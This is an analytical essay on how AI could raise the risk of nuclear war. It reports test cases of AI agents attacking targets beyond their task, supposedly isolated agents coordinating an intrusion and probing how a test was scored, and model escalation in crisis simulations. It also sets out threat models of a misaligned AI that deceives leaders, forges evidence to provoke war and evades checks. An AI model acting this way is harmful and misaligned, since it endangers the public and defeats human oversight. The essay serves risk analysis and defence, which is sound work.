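AI systems have become much more capable hackers in 2026. In February OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, treated a new model as "High" risk in cybersecurity for the first time. Seven months later it said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). OpenAI limits Astra's full hacking capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced requests.

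UK AISI tested an early version of Astra on a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside its assigned task without being asked. Such attacks reach victims through software or suppliers they trust. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did the same in 6.3 per cent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

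In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how the test was scored.

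None of these cases involved a nuclear system. Hugging Face operates over the internet, and UK AISI's targets were simulated. Neither attack required crossing into a network with no outside connection, obtaining codes held elsewhere or getting officers to turn keys. The success rates therefore do not measure the chance that an AI could cause a launch. OpenAI's "Critical" label is the company's own assessment of general hacking ability.

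The cases are still relevant to how an AI might behave, because agents attacked a real organisation without being told to, and did so in large numbers despite an attempt to keep them isolated. AI may also make it cheaper to discover new weaknesses, which the Defense Science Board thought required well-funded experts. AI would probably help less with tampering that requires access to a factory or an insider. Defenders can use AI to find weaknesses too, but they have to test each repair before they trust it in a nuclear system, while an attacker may need only one weakness that the defenders missed.

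### Acting on suspicion

An intrusion could also push leaders towards war without changing any data or disabling any weapon. A government that finds an intruder in its command network may not know whether the intruder came to steal secrets or to disable its weapons, because preparations for the two can look the same. If it feared sabotage during a crisis, it might use its weapons while it still could. The political scientist Stephen Cimbala, whom Futter quotes, warned that a state facing "a sudden burst of holes" in its warning and response systems might strike first instead of waiting to retaliate.

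After the failure at F.E. Warren, physically inspecting all 50 missile sites took several hours, even in peacetime. In a crisis, leaders might have to decide before technicians could tell them whether the weapons still worked.

Governments also have reason to suspect each other. American doctrine includes using cyberattacks to stop an enemy's missiles before launch, and Futter thought such attacks might explain a series of failed North Korean missile tests in 2017. A government that found an AI in its network might therefore blame a rival state. Futter found no formal international agreement linking cyber and nuclear weapons. He suggested that states could promise not to target each other's nuclear systems, though compliance would be very difficult to check. An AI wouldn't be bound by such a promise, but a government that trusted the promise might be slower to blame a rival.

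If officers know that someone has broken into the warning system, they also have good reason to doubt an attack that appears on its screens. An AI trying to convince them of a fake attack would therefore have to stay hidden, whereas one trying to make leaders fear for their weapons would need them to discover an intrusion. That fear would probably be greatest in a country with a small arsenal and no submarines at sea, since one successful intrusion might leave it unable to retaliate.

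## AI advice inside the chain of command

An AI installed by the armed forces could influence a launch decision without breaking into any system. If it sorted the warning data or helped write the president's briefing, its work would reach him through people he trusts, and he might never learn that an AI had contributed. Governments have promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but these promises mostly cover the decision and the launch, and few clearly cover the advice that comes before them.

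### Where AI is coming in

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Swedish peace research institute, divides the present and possible uses of AI in nuclear command into strategic warning, targeting and decision support. Warning software searches satellite and radar data for signs of an attack. Decision support is a looser category that includes analysing intelligence and passing it to leaders, sometimes with recommended actions.

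Missile warning already depends partly on automatic systems, although people still interpret the results. Agahi reports that in 2024 the arms manufacturer Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it was likely to be a missile. Other software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect signs that a sensor was faulty. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so software that caught future ones would make war less likely.

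There is much less sign of AI choosing nuclear options. AI Frontiers cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". But Shanahan, the retired Air Force general, expects AI to play a larger part in supporting nuclear decisions over the next decade. He also worries about AI tools bought for other purposes. American agencies are trying out language models for routine office and planning work, and an assessment written with a model's help could later feed into nuclear planning without anyone mentioning that AI helped write it.

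Short decision times encourage automation. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. No committee could meet in that time, and a person could do little more than read a screen. Su and colleagues think this time pressure gives Pakistan a significant incentive to use more AI.

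### What governments have promised

Under the definition the US Department of Defense adopted in 2012, a human "in the loop" selects and authorises a weapon's targets. A human "on the loop" supervises, and can stop, a system that can choose and attack targets on its own. If nobody can stop the system, the human is "out of the loop" and the system is fully automatic.

These definitions describe weapons and don't fit advice very well. A program that summarises intelligence reports doesn't select targets or fire weapons. A president who reads the summary, believes it and orders a strike counts as a human in the loop, however misleading the summary was.

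The Arms Control Association has collected the official statements. The table lists the main ones and the part of the process each one covers.

| Statement | Key wording | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, August 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Information and execution |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
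| Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 | AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a presidential order takes "positive human actions" | Execution |
| India, February 2026 | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" | Decisions |
| United States, May 2026 | A human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use | Information and execution |
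| Russia, 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (machine translation) | Not specified |

Section 1638 covers only what happens after the president has decided, while the Biden-Xi statement and India's statement cover only the decision itself. A leader misled by a false AI assessment could order a launch without violating any of the three.

The 2022 paper and the American statement of 2026 go further because they include the word "informing". Read strictly, it could mean that people must assess the evidence themselves before it reaches the president, but it could also mean only that somebody glances at an AI summary before forwarding it. Nobody has settled which reading is correct, and Shanahan points out that the 2022 paper doesn't mention AI. The US State Department put almost the same sentence into a draft declaration on military AI,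 then left it out of the final version.

According to the Arms Control Association, there are no agreed rules on how AI may be used in nuclear operations, and the major nuclear powers are not discussing how to put the principle of human control into practice. Su and colleagues add that some governments may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, and others a human on the loop. Russia has opposed including phrases such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. That objection is fair, but it does not resolve the lack of agreed rules.

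Russia and Pakistan set out their views on human control in response to UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, which concerns military AI in general. In late 2025 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Neither resolution binds states.

### How readily people follow a machine

A human check on AI advice is useful only if the human sometimes disagrees. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence or one's own judgement, makes disagreement less likely. Su and colleagues fear that officers could, over time, mistake a program's suggestions for their own conclusions.

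In 2003, failures in the American Patriot missile's automatic tracking and identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

Horowitz and Kahn also ran an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and said whether each belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds they did ten timed ones, with 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, sometimes wrong, from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

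Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those who knew least about AI switched about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a little more knowledge and experience, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Trust in the AI seems to have risen with a little familiarity and fallen with more. Participants switched slightly more often in the harder rounds, which gave them less time and a worse view of the aircraft.

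The 23 per cent probably understates how often people changed their answer when the advice disagreed with them, because it also counts cases where the advice agreed and they had no reason to switch. With only two possible answers, if the advice was right about half the time, it would have agreed with about half of the first answers. On that assumption, people switched in nearly half of the cases where it disagreed.

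But switching was often sensible. Horowitz and Kahn counted every switch, including those from a wrong answer to a right one, so the rate does not measure bias alone. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to advice. A warning officer who has spent years reading sensor data has much better reason to trust his own judgment, and participants who did well in practice did switch less often. The president's civilian advisers, most of whom have had little exposure to the launch process, may be more like the participants.

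The experiment may also overstate how well a president would judge AI advice in a briefing. Participants gave an answer before they saw the advice, so they had something to compare it with. A president who first learns of a crisis from a summary has no earlier answer to use this way.

### Language models in simulated crises

If leaders rely on AI advice, it matters whether that advice favors escalation or restraint. Researchers have tested this by giving language models simulated nuclear crises to handle.

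In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full strategic nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model made a concession, even when losing. Players reached full strategic war only three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, but the game replaced its choice under a rule that occasionally made a player's action more drastic to imitate accidents.

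GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every match against another model. With one, it used them every time and won 75 per cent of its matches. The games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference. A tester who had seen only the games without a deadline would have thought the model very restrained, but real launch decisions have very short deadlines.

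The second study tested models as advisers rather than players. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of them crises in which a state had to decide how far to escalate. They varied the country and the wording and ran every version five times on each of eight models, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crises, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear weapons.

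Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. This share depended more on which country the models were advising than on how the scenario was worded. Across all models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this a bias, because some countries' real policies rely more on nuclear threats. Wording that described a danger to the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the share by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The other five models showed no significant change.

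The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

Nuclear use is far more common in the figure of 95 per cent of games than in the figure of under 2 per cent of answers, partly because the first counts whole games and the second counts single answers. Payne's players made about 31 choices per game between them. If each choice independently had a 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47 per cent of games would include at least one. The game's rules probably explain much of the remaining gap between 47 and 95 per cent. After each turn, the side that had taken the more drastic action gained territory in proportion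 to the difference, and a big enough lead won the game. The victory conditions included no penalty for killing civilians. Players who wanted to win therefore had good reason to escalate, and the game left out some of the reasons a real leader has for restraint.

For that reason, neither study is evidence of what presidents would do. Leaders can die in a nuclear war, along with their families and voters, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Neither study ran the same crises with human players for comparison, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China war game, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts. The studies are better evidence about AI advisers. A model that often lists a nuclear threat among its recommendations could make such threats seem normal to the staff who use it, even if it almost never recommends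 a strike.

### Would a leader defer to an AI?

An article in AI Frontiers argued in June 2026 that this line of research misses the point, because no leader will let an AI decide on nuclear war. It argues that politicians are confident in their own judgement, and that a president who wouldn't let a machine pick a Supreme Court justice certainly wouldn't let one choose whether to destroy a country, or follow its advice against his own view. According to the article, a democratic leader who proposed giving AI that role would face public outrage. It reports that only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". It adds that dictators are even less willing to share power.

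The article also argues that armed forces have little use for AI in this role. AI helps them in conventional war because targets move and they have to make thousands of small decisions quickly. Nuclear planners mostly choose large, fixed targets years ahead. There is no data from past nuclear wars to train a model on, and an enemy might be able to fool a model by manipulating its inputs. AI Frontiers points to the 2026 war with Iran, in which all sides used AI heavily, though nobody has linked AI to the decision to start the war.

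This is a strong case against one fear, that a leader will knowingly hand the launch decision to an AI. The incentives it describes apply to very different governments and would remain if the law changed. It also explains why Biden and Xi could agree so easily, since neither had ever wanted to hand over the decision.

Shanahan had already raised a different danger, that AI may shape what leaders are told without their knowing it. He adds that in a real crisis they may have no time to ask. A confident president could reject every recommendation from a machine and still rely on a general whose briefing drew on AI.

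Suppose that 40 intelligence reports about an enemy's missile units arrive overnight. Most describe a routine exercise, but six would also fit preparations for war. An AI program condenses the 40 reports into one page that covers only those six. An analyst checks the page against its sources and finds every sentence accurate, and a general repeats it to the president. The president still uses his own judgement, but he applies it to facts that an AI selected.

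AI Frontiers reports that fabricated images and recordings have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated pictures online. It also says that leaders under time pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. If so, a program that drafted the first list of options could influence the outcome without recommending any of them.

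The two sides disagree less than they seem to. AI Frontiers is probably right that self-confident leaders won't defer to an AI, but self-confidence doesn't help them notice what an AI summary leaves out, and it might make them slower to ask for the original reports. No public experiment has tested leaders or their staff with such summaries, so it is unknown how often one would change a nuclear decision.

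### A mistaken adviser and a misaligned one

An AI that is merely mistaken, with no preference for war, might overlook some real attacks and report some false ones. Its errors would appear in exercises as well as in crises, so engineers could find them by comparing its assessments with what had happened. Asking it the same question several times would also expose many errors, since the models in Jensen and colleagues' study often changed their answers.

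A misaligned AI adviser that wanted a nuclear war would have a reason to give accurate advice almost all the time, because this would earn it trust and a wider role. It would gain nothing by lying in an exercise. If it planned to mislead the president only in a real crisis, its record after a thousand exercises would be the same as an honest adviser's. It would also have no reason to change its answer when asked again, so consistency is not much reassurance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most consistent model on the crisis questions, also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

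In Payne's games, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time when the stakes were low. Once it was escalating to nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced, and its opponents never adjusted. Reliability at low stakes can therefore be poor evidence of reliability at high stakes. The result does not show that the model was misaligned, because the rules allowed bluffing and rewarded winning.

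If a program made independent mistakes in reading radar data and in summarising intelligence, the two results would sometimes conflict and an officer might notice. A misaligned program that did both jobs could make them agree. The president would then hear that two separate sources supported the warning, when both had passed through the same system. Using models from different developers would make it harder to coordinate the results. But the models in the benchmark disagreed so often for ordinary reasons that staff might learn to ignore disagreements, including one caused by a misaligned model.

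People with access to the original data are the best protection against either kind. They could check all the reports, not just those a summary cites. The officers who call the sensor sites already do something similar for missile warnings. Shanahan recommends that national security leaders at least require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who knew that a program had chosen the six reports could ask about the other 34, but he would need someone on the call who had read them.

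## War provoked by a third party

A misaligned AI could start a war between two nuclear-armed states without having a place in either side's armed forces, by staging an incident that one state blamed on the other. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a war that a third party deliberately sets off between two other states.

### A Cold War worry

The idea of catalytic war dates from the late 1950s, when analysts expected more countries to build nuclear weapons and feared that one of them might push the United States and the Soviet Union into war. In 1959, Arthur Lee Burns, a political scientist in Australia, wrote a paper on the rationale of catalytic war. Donald Kobe published *A theory of catalytic war* in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in 1962.

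In *The Arms Race and Its Hazards*, Herman Kahn (1960), the strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, found it difficult to imagine China or France being able to start an accidental war if the superpowers had made sensible plans to prevent one. He also struggled to see why either would want to, except in a crisis that such a war would help, when the superpowers would probably be on their guard. But he suspected that sober analysts like himself were underestimating the danger. He cited a comparison with a ball balanced on top of a cup, which stays there through every plausible disturbance but falls when an implausible one comes along.

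Two years later, in *Some Problems in the Near Future*, Kahn (1962) described what the implausible disturbance might be. He asked how a country should react if submarine-launched missiles destroyed two of its cities and it couldn't tell who had fired them. If there were an obvious suspect, a third power could attack at less risk to itself. Private groups might do the same with suitcase bombs. He also thought that a large power could fake a missile launch by a small one to justify attacking it. Kahn guessed that the world had thirty or forty years before its system reached breaking point, but that period ended around 2002 without a catalytic nuclear war.

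Thomas Schelling (1960) retold the plot of Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*, in which Albania bombs Naples, somebody unknown bombs Tel Aviv, and Cairo bombs Washington after British and American threats. The Americans retaliate against Russia, because someone had to decide within minutes and apparently got it wrong. Schelling commented on such stories that "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A third party's mischief leads to war only if a government decides to attack, and he found it hard to imagine a government doing so unless it believed that whoever struck first would have an enormous advantage.

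By the 1980s specialists rated the danger low. Henry Rowen, a former president of RAND, wrote about catalytic war for *Hawks, Doves, and Owls*, a Harvard study of how a nuclear war might begin. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, he thought it unlikely that a third country's quarrel or a terrorist group would draw the superpowers into nuclear war, since both had a clear interest in avoiding it. Another contributor, Paul Bracken, worried more that a country whose ship or submarine sank might hastily conclude that a larger attack had begun. That mistake could follow an accident, but a third party could also try to cause it deliberately.

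### What a provocateur needs

A catalytic war requires two nuclear-armed states that already suspect each other. One must blame the other for some event, and the accused state must be unable to clear itself, because there is too little time or its rival won't believe a denial. A third party must also expect to gain from the war, or not mind what it would lose.

It is hard to meet all these conditions at once. If an incident were terrible enough to justify a nuclear strike, governments would investigate it as thoroughly as they could. A small incident would get less scrutiny, but few leaders would go to war over it. The provocateur's best chance is probably a small incident in the middle of a crisis, when leaders already expect an attack and are looking for signs of one.

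The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the word "catalytic" differently. He uses it to describe a small nuclear state's posture of threatening to reveal or use its weapons to make a powerful patron, usually the United States, intervene on its behalf. His examples are Israel during most of the Cold War, South Africa, and Pakistan from the 1980s. South Africa planned to neither confirm nor deny at first that it had the bomb, then tell Western governments privately if it was in serious danger, and test a weapon openly if they still didn't help.

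A state with this posture needs its patron to know exactly who is making the threat, whereas someone provoking a catalytic war has to stay hidden. The small state also wants to be rescued, which does not require its patron to go to war with anyone. Someone might still exploit the posture by forging signs that a small state was readying its weapons, which could bring its patron into a crisis, and perhaps the other side's patron too.

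### Why no nuclear case has occurred

This is partly because nuclear attacks are hard to disguise. Satellites that detect a missile's heat also show where it took off, and scientists can study the debris of an explosion for clues to where the nuclear material came from. An attack by Kahn's unidentified submarine would be harder to trace, but only a handful of states have submarines that can fire nuclear missiles, so there would be few suspects.

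The superpowers also set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so that they could ask each other what was happening. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. The US Navy sent planes towards the scene, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders why, so that they would not mistake the planes for an attack. The hotline let one superpower explain a sudden military movement that a third country had caused. But the case doesn't show how the hotline would work in a deliberate provocation, because Israel said it had misidentified the ship.

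In 1971 the two governments promised to tell each other at once about any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. According to Hermann, they agreed in 1987 to open nuclear risk reduction centres in both capitals, which grew out of a 1982 proposal by three American senators. Schelling had recommended this kind of contact in 1960. He thought that asking the other side to wait until the situation was clearer, and telling it that you knew an accident had happened, might keep it from reacting to its own guesses. He also saw that a hotline alone isn't enough once both sides are on high alert, because neither wants to relax first and they need some way to stand down together.

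Leaders have also been very reluctant to use nuclear weapons at all. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, asks why nuclear weapons are used so often in planners' scenarios when they have not been used in war since 1945, and suggests that the scenarios leave out how politically difficult it is to decide to use them. A third party trying to provoke a nuclear war has to overcome this difficulty in at least one government.

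Third states had reasons not to trick the superpowers into war. Such a state would probably suffer from the fallout and economic collapse, and if either superpower discovered the trick beforehand, the state could expect severe punishment. Terrorists had less to lose but had no nuclear weapons. Nobody is known to have seriously attempted to start a nuclear catalytic war, so the absence of one is better evidence that potential provocateurs lacked the motive or means than that attribution and hotlines would have stopped them.

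### Provocation without a bomb

James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (2021) that AI has changed how a third party could provoke a nuclear war. He describes manipulating two nuclear rivals as an increasingly plausible alternative to obtaining a nuclear weapon. A terrorist group that could never build a bomb might be able to forge a video or falsify data.

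The Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* sets out three fictional scenarios. In one, a group attacks two states through their computer networks and makes each think the other is responsible. The article's term for this is a "double-sided" catalytic attack. In another, somebody floods social media and open-source mapping sites with false satellite images of one state's mobile missile launchers on the move, and its rival strikes first. In the last, a state hires hackers to make a video of a rival's commanders plotting an attack and leaks it into the AI system that a third state uses to collect intelligence.

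Johnson expects such plots to become easier because officials receive more information than they can check, command systems are becoming more automated, and forgeries are getting cheaper and better. Leaders in a crisis tend to see what they expect to see, and Johnson adds that people judge a forgery mainly by what they already believe, so they can accept a fake even when it is easy to disprove.

These scenarios illustrate how a plot might work, but they show little about how likely one is. Each moves from a forgery to a military strike in about a sentence. Schelling's question is why a government would think it had to attack before checking. Images of launchers on social media would not usually be reason enough for a government with its own satellites. Johnson accepts that the plots could fail if software exposed the forgery or the accused state offered reassurance through a private channel.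 His argument is strongest for states that have weaker warning systems or fear for their survival, and he names North Korea, Pakistan and India. *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the Arms Control Association's review of Johnson's later book on the subject, called the book the most important in recent years on preventing nuclear war.

A Rethink Priorities author guessed that AI systems built for limited tasks would make nuclear war over the next thirty years about 30 per cent more likely. He attributed about a fifth of that increase to leaders having worse information, a category that includes deepfakes and false warnings from hacked systems. Worse information alone would therefore make nuclear war about 6 per cent more likely. He called the numbers subjective and assumed that no AI would transform the world in that period, so they don't cover an AI capable of planning its own campaign to provoke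 a war.

### Forgeries in real crises

A phone call during the 2008 Mumbai attacks is the closest thing to a catalytic attempt in recent decades. On 28 November, while gunmen from a Pakistani militant group were still fighting in the city, somebody who claimed to be India's foreign minister reportedly rang Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, and threatened war. Pakistan put its air force on high alert. The real minister, Pranab Mukherjee, denied making the call, and the alert ended without a clash. The crisis made the threat believable even without a cloned voice or forged documents.

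In 2016 a website called AWD News reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. The Israeli defence ministry then said that the report was false. A quick check would have shown that the defence minister to whom the article attributed the threat had left office months before. Asif's mistake did little harm because he only wrote a tweet, and Israel had time to answer it.

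Forgers used AI to create false military reports during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. Nazir and Imtiaz, in *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, report that after India's strikes on 10 May, synthetic audio of a senior Pakistani commander announcing a nuclear alert circulated with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. They write that the clips spread faster than any intelligence service could verify them, but they name no decision that the clips affected. A fake video from that week showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two aircraft. Hundreds of thousands of people viewed it, and some Indian news outlets repeated it, before fact-checkers traced the footage to an older press conference.

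India and Pakistan agreed to a ceasefire on the same day as the supposed nuclear alert, after their directors of military operations spoke by telephone. Nazir and Imtiaz say the two countries have no hotline "worthy of the name", which seems too harsh given that call. The forgeries may have angered the public and made compromise harder, but they did not prevent the ceasefire.

Denials worked in 2008 and 2016 because the other side believed them. A guilty government would also deny everything, so a denial is much less convincing between states that expect each other to lie. Evidence from outsiders can help in such cases. When Russia claimed in October 2022 that Ukraine was preparing a "dirty bomb", Ukraine invited inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, who visited three sites and reported in early November that they had found no sign of undeclared nuclear work. The inspection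 was fast, but it still took days, which is far too long for a leader who thinks missiles are about to land.

### An AI as the provocateur

An AI that wanted a nuclear war could choose which rivals to set against each other. A militant group usually has one enemy, and a government cares about a few neighbours, but an AI with no particular enemy could watch every pair of hostile nuclear states and wait for a crisis. It might not have to create suspicion between them, because AI Frontiers argues that competition over military AI is already making governments feel less secure, partly because they cannot count a rival's AI capabilities as they could count its missiles. It compares this with the "bomber gap" and "missile gap" of the 1950s, imaginary Soviet advantages that contributed to the Cuban missile crisis.

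An AI would also have an advantage in faking a convincing incident. People tend to believe a story when several sources seem to agree, and one system could produce fake video, witnesses, leaked documents and expert commentary together. Human teams have done this on a small scale. In 2014, residents of St. Mary Parish in Louisiana received a text message warning of toxic fumes from a chemical plant. Fake news pages repeated the story, and a YouTube video showed a supposed Islamic State fighter beside footage of an explosion. The plant's owners soon denied the story, and anybody nearby could see that nothing had exploded.

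That hoax also shows the limits of fabrication. An AI couldn't fake a nuclear explosion with videos, because other countries would look for the shock waves and radiation and find none. It would have to either invent something that only a few people could check, such as a secret order or a planned assassination, or cause something real, such as a power cut, and forge only the evidence of who was responsible. Governments would be slow to establish who had caused a power cut through a cyberattack, but leaders would also have no deadline for responding to it.

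The AI would therefore depend on people having too little time or trust to check. It could choose when to act, and it might combine forged evidence of a motive with a false warning from a hacked sensor, which would leave them little time to decide. Some channels would be difficult to corrupt. The Washington–Moscow hotline has always carried written messages over dedicated links, so a cloned voice would not work on it. An ordinary telephone call between two generals offers less protection, unless they know each other well or use agreed codes.

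Kahn expected the superpowers to watch any country whose own crisis gave it a motive for starting a war. An AI might have no such crisis, so nobody would know to look for it. Nobody could deter it by threatening to retaliate either, since it has no territory to bomb. Exposure would still be a danger to the AI, because its operators could shut it down or cut off its accounts. But it would only have to stay hidden until one side attacked. A government that traced the forgery to a foreign company's AI might also blame that company's government.

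On the other hand, a nuclear war would destroy things an AI depends on, including electricity supplies, data centres, the people who repair them, and the factories in Taiwan where the most advanced chips are mainly made. An AI that wanted to keep running, for whatever purpose, would have a strong reason to prevent a war between the United States and China, at least until it could manage without human industry. This dependence makes an AI less likely to want nuclear war, but it wouldn't stop one that cared more about the war than about surviving it. An AI would also have less reason to avoid starting a regional war, which might leave most of the world's data centres standing.

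An AI could also try many times. Suppose that a forged incident succeeds only if leaders take it seriously, blame the rival, fail to check it in time, and respond in a way that leads to nuclear use. If each step has a one-in-five chance, about one attempt in 625 succeeds, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is about 15 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, and real attempts would not be independent, because each exposed forgery would make officials more suspicious of the next. Exposed forgeries might also make officials distrust a genuine recording that could have calmed a crisis.

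### Valid orders on both sides

If a third party succeeded in provoking a war, the locks on nuclear weapons would not stop it, because the leaders on both sides would be giving valid orders. For example, if forged evidence convinced one country's leader that a rival was about to attack, and he ordered a first strike, the codes and the two-person rule would not block his order, just as they would not block any other valid order based on false information.

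The rival's satellites and radars then detect the missiles. Officers confirm that the attack is real, and their leader orders retaliation. That leader is wrong only about the reason for the attack, which the first leader ordered because he misjudged his rival's plans. The two-sensor rule might catch a false warning, but here both types of sensor would detect a real attack.

Nuclear use might also come at the end of a longer conflict. Forged evidence of a massacre could lead to an air strike, the air strike to a ground war, and the ground war to a nuclear threat. By then, everything in a leader's briefing might be true, because the dead soldiers and lost territory would be real. Proof that the massacre never happened might therefore not end the fighting.

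A slower conflict gives governments, journalists and allies far more time to discover the forgery, and gives leaders many chances to stop. Rethink Priorities points out that violence between nuclear powers does not necessarily lead to nuclear war. India and Pakistan fought in 1999 and 2025 without using nuclear weapons, though nobody is known to have secretly worked to prolong either conflict.

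## How many people an AI would have to influence

A misaligned AI might be able to provoke a war between two rivals without access to weapons, by deceiving only one leader and the advisers who could correct him. To launch a missile itself, it would need a launch code it didn't have and the cooperation of several officers.

### The routes compared

The table lists the fewest people who would have to be wrong or complicit for each route to work. It leaves out people who would only be carrying out a valid order. The rows describe the American system, except for the British submarine and the provoked war.

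| Route | Who must be wrong or complicit | Technical barriers that remain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking over a missile's controls remotely | Launch crews, unless the AI could bypass them | No internet connection; unlock codes kept elsewhere; keys that people turn by hand | Unauthorised launch |
| Recruiting or deceiving land-based missile crews | Four officers in two launch centres, and somebody who can supply the code | Unlock code; message authentication | Unauthorised launch |
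| Deceiving a British submarine crew | The captain and several officers | No outside code, but the submarine is very hard to contact | Unauthorised launch |
| Impersonating the president | Officers at the command centre | The president's identity code | Unauthorised launch |
| Faking a missile attack | The president and warning officers at several sites | Two kinds of sensor; voice checks with the sensor sites | Misinformed order |
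| Deceiving the president in peacetime, with no attack on the screens | The president, senior officers at the command centre and probably the STRATCOM commander | None that would stop a genuine order | Misinformed order |
| Deceiving the president during a war | The president, and perhaps whoever briefs him | None that would stop a genuine order | Misinformed order |
| Provoking a war between two states | One state's leader, and any advisers who could expose the forgery | None that would stop a genuine order | Misinformed order |

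Deceiving the president in peacetime could require influencing about as many people as recruiting two missile crews. The two results differ more in whether those people have the codes and what they would have to do. The crews would need a code from outside their bunkers, and if they knew what the AI wanted, they would have to betray their country. The president and his commanders can already supply every code, and they would only have to make a mistake.

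The British submarine is an exception, because its crew could launch without any outside code.

### Shared causes

A two-person rule makes an unauthorised act less likely because both people would have to join it. If each of two officers has a 1 in 100 chance of joining, and their reasons are unrelated, the chance that both join is 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that a tenth of each officer's risk comes from a shared cause, such as one convincing message that reaches both. In a million cases, this shared cause would lead both to join 1,000 times. Each officer's separate risk is then 9 in 1,000, so both would join for unrelated reasons another 81 times. The total is 1,081 in a million, or about 1 in 925. The risk is more than ten times higher than before, although neither officer is less reliable. If all the risk is shared, the chance is 1 in 100 and the second officer adds no protection.

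Requiring more officers to take part in a launch adds little protection if a single cause could sway all of them. If four officers each had a 1 in 100 chance of joining, independently of the others, all four would join once in 100 million cases. But if a tenth of each officer's risk came from a cause that swayed all four together, they would all join about once in 1,000 cases, and adding more officers could not bring the rate below that.

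These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows how often an officer would join such an act. But AI could plausibly increase the shared part of the risk. A human recruiter would usually have to win over each officer separately, whereas an AI could send every officer a tailored version of the same forged evidence at once.

### When more safeguards make things worse

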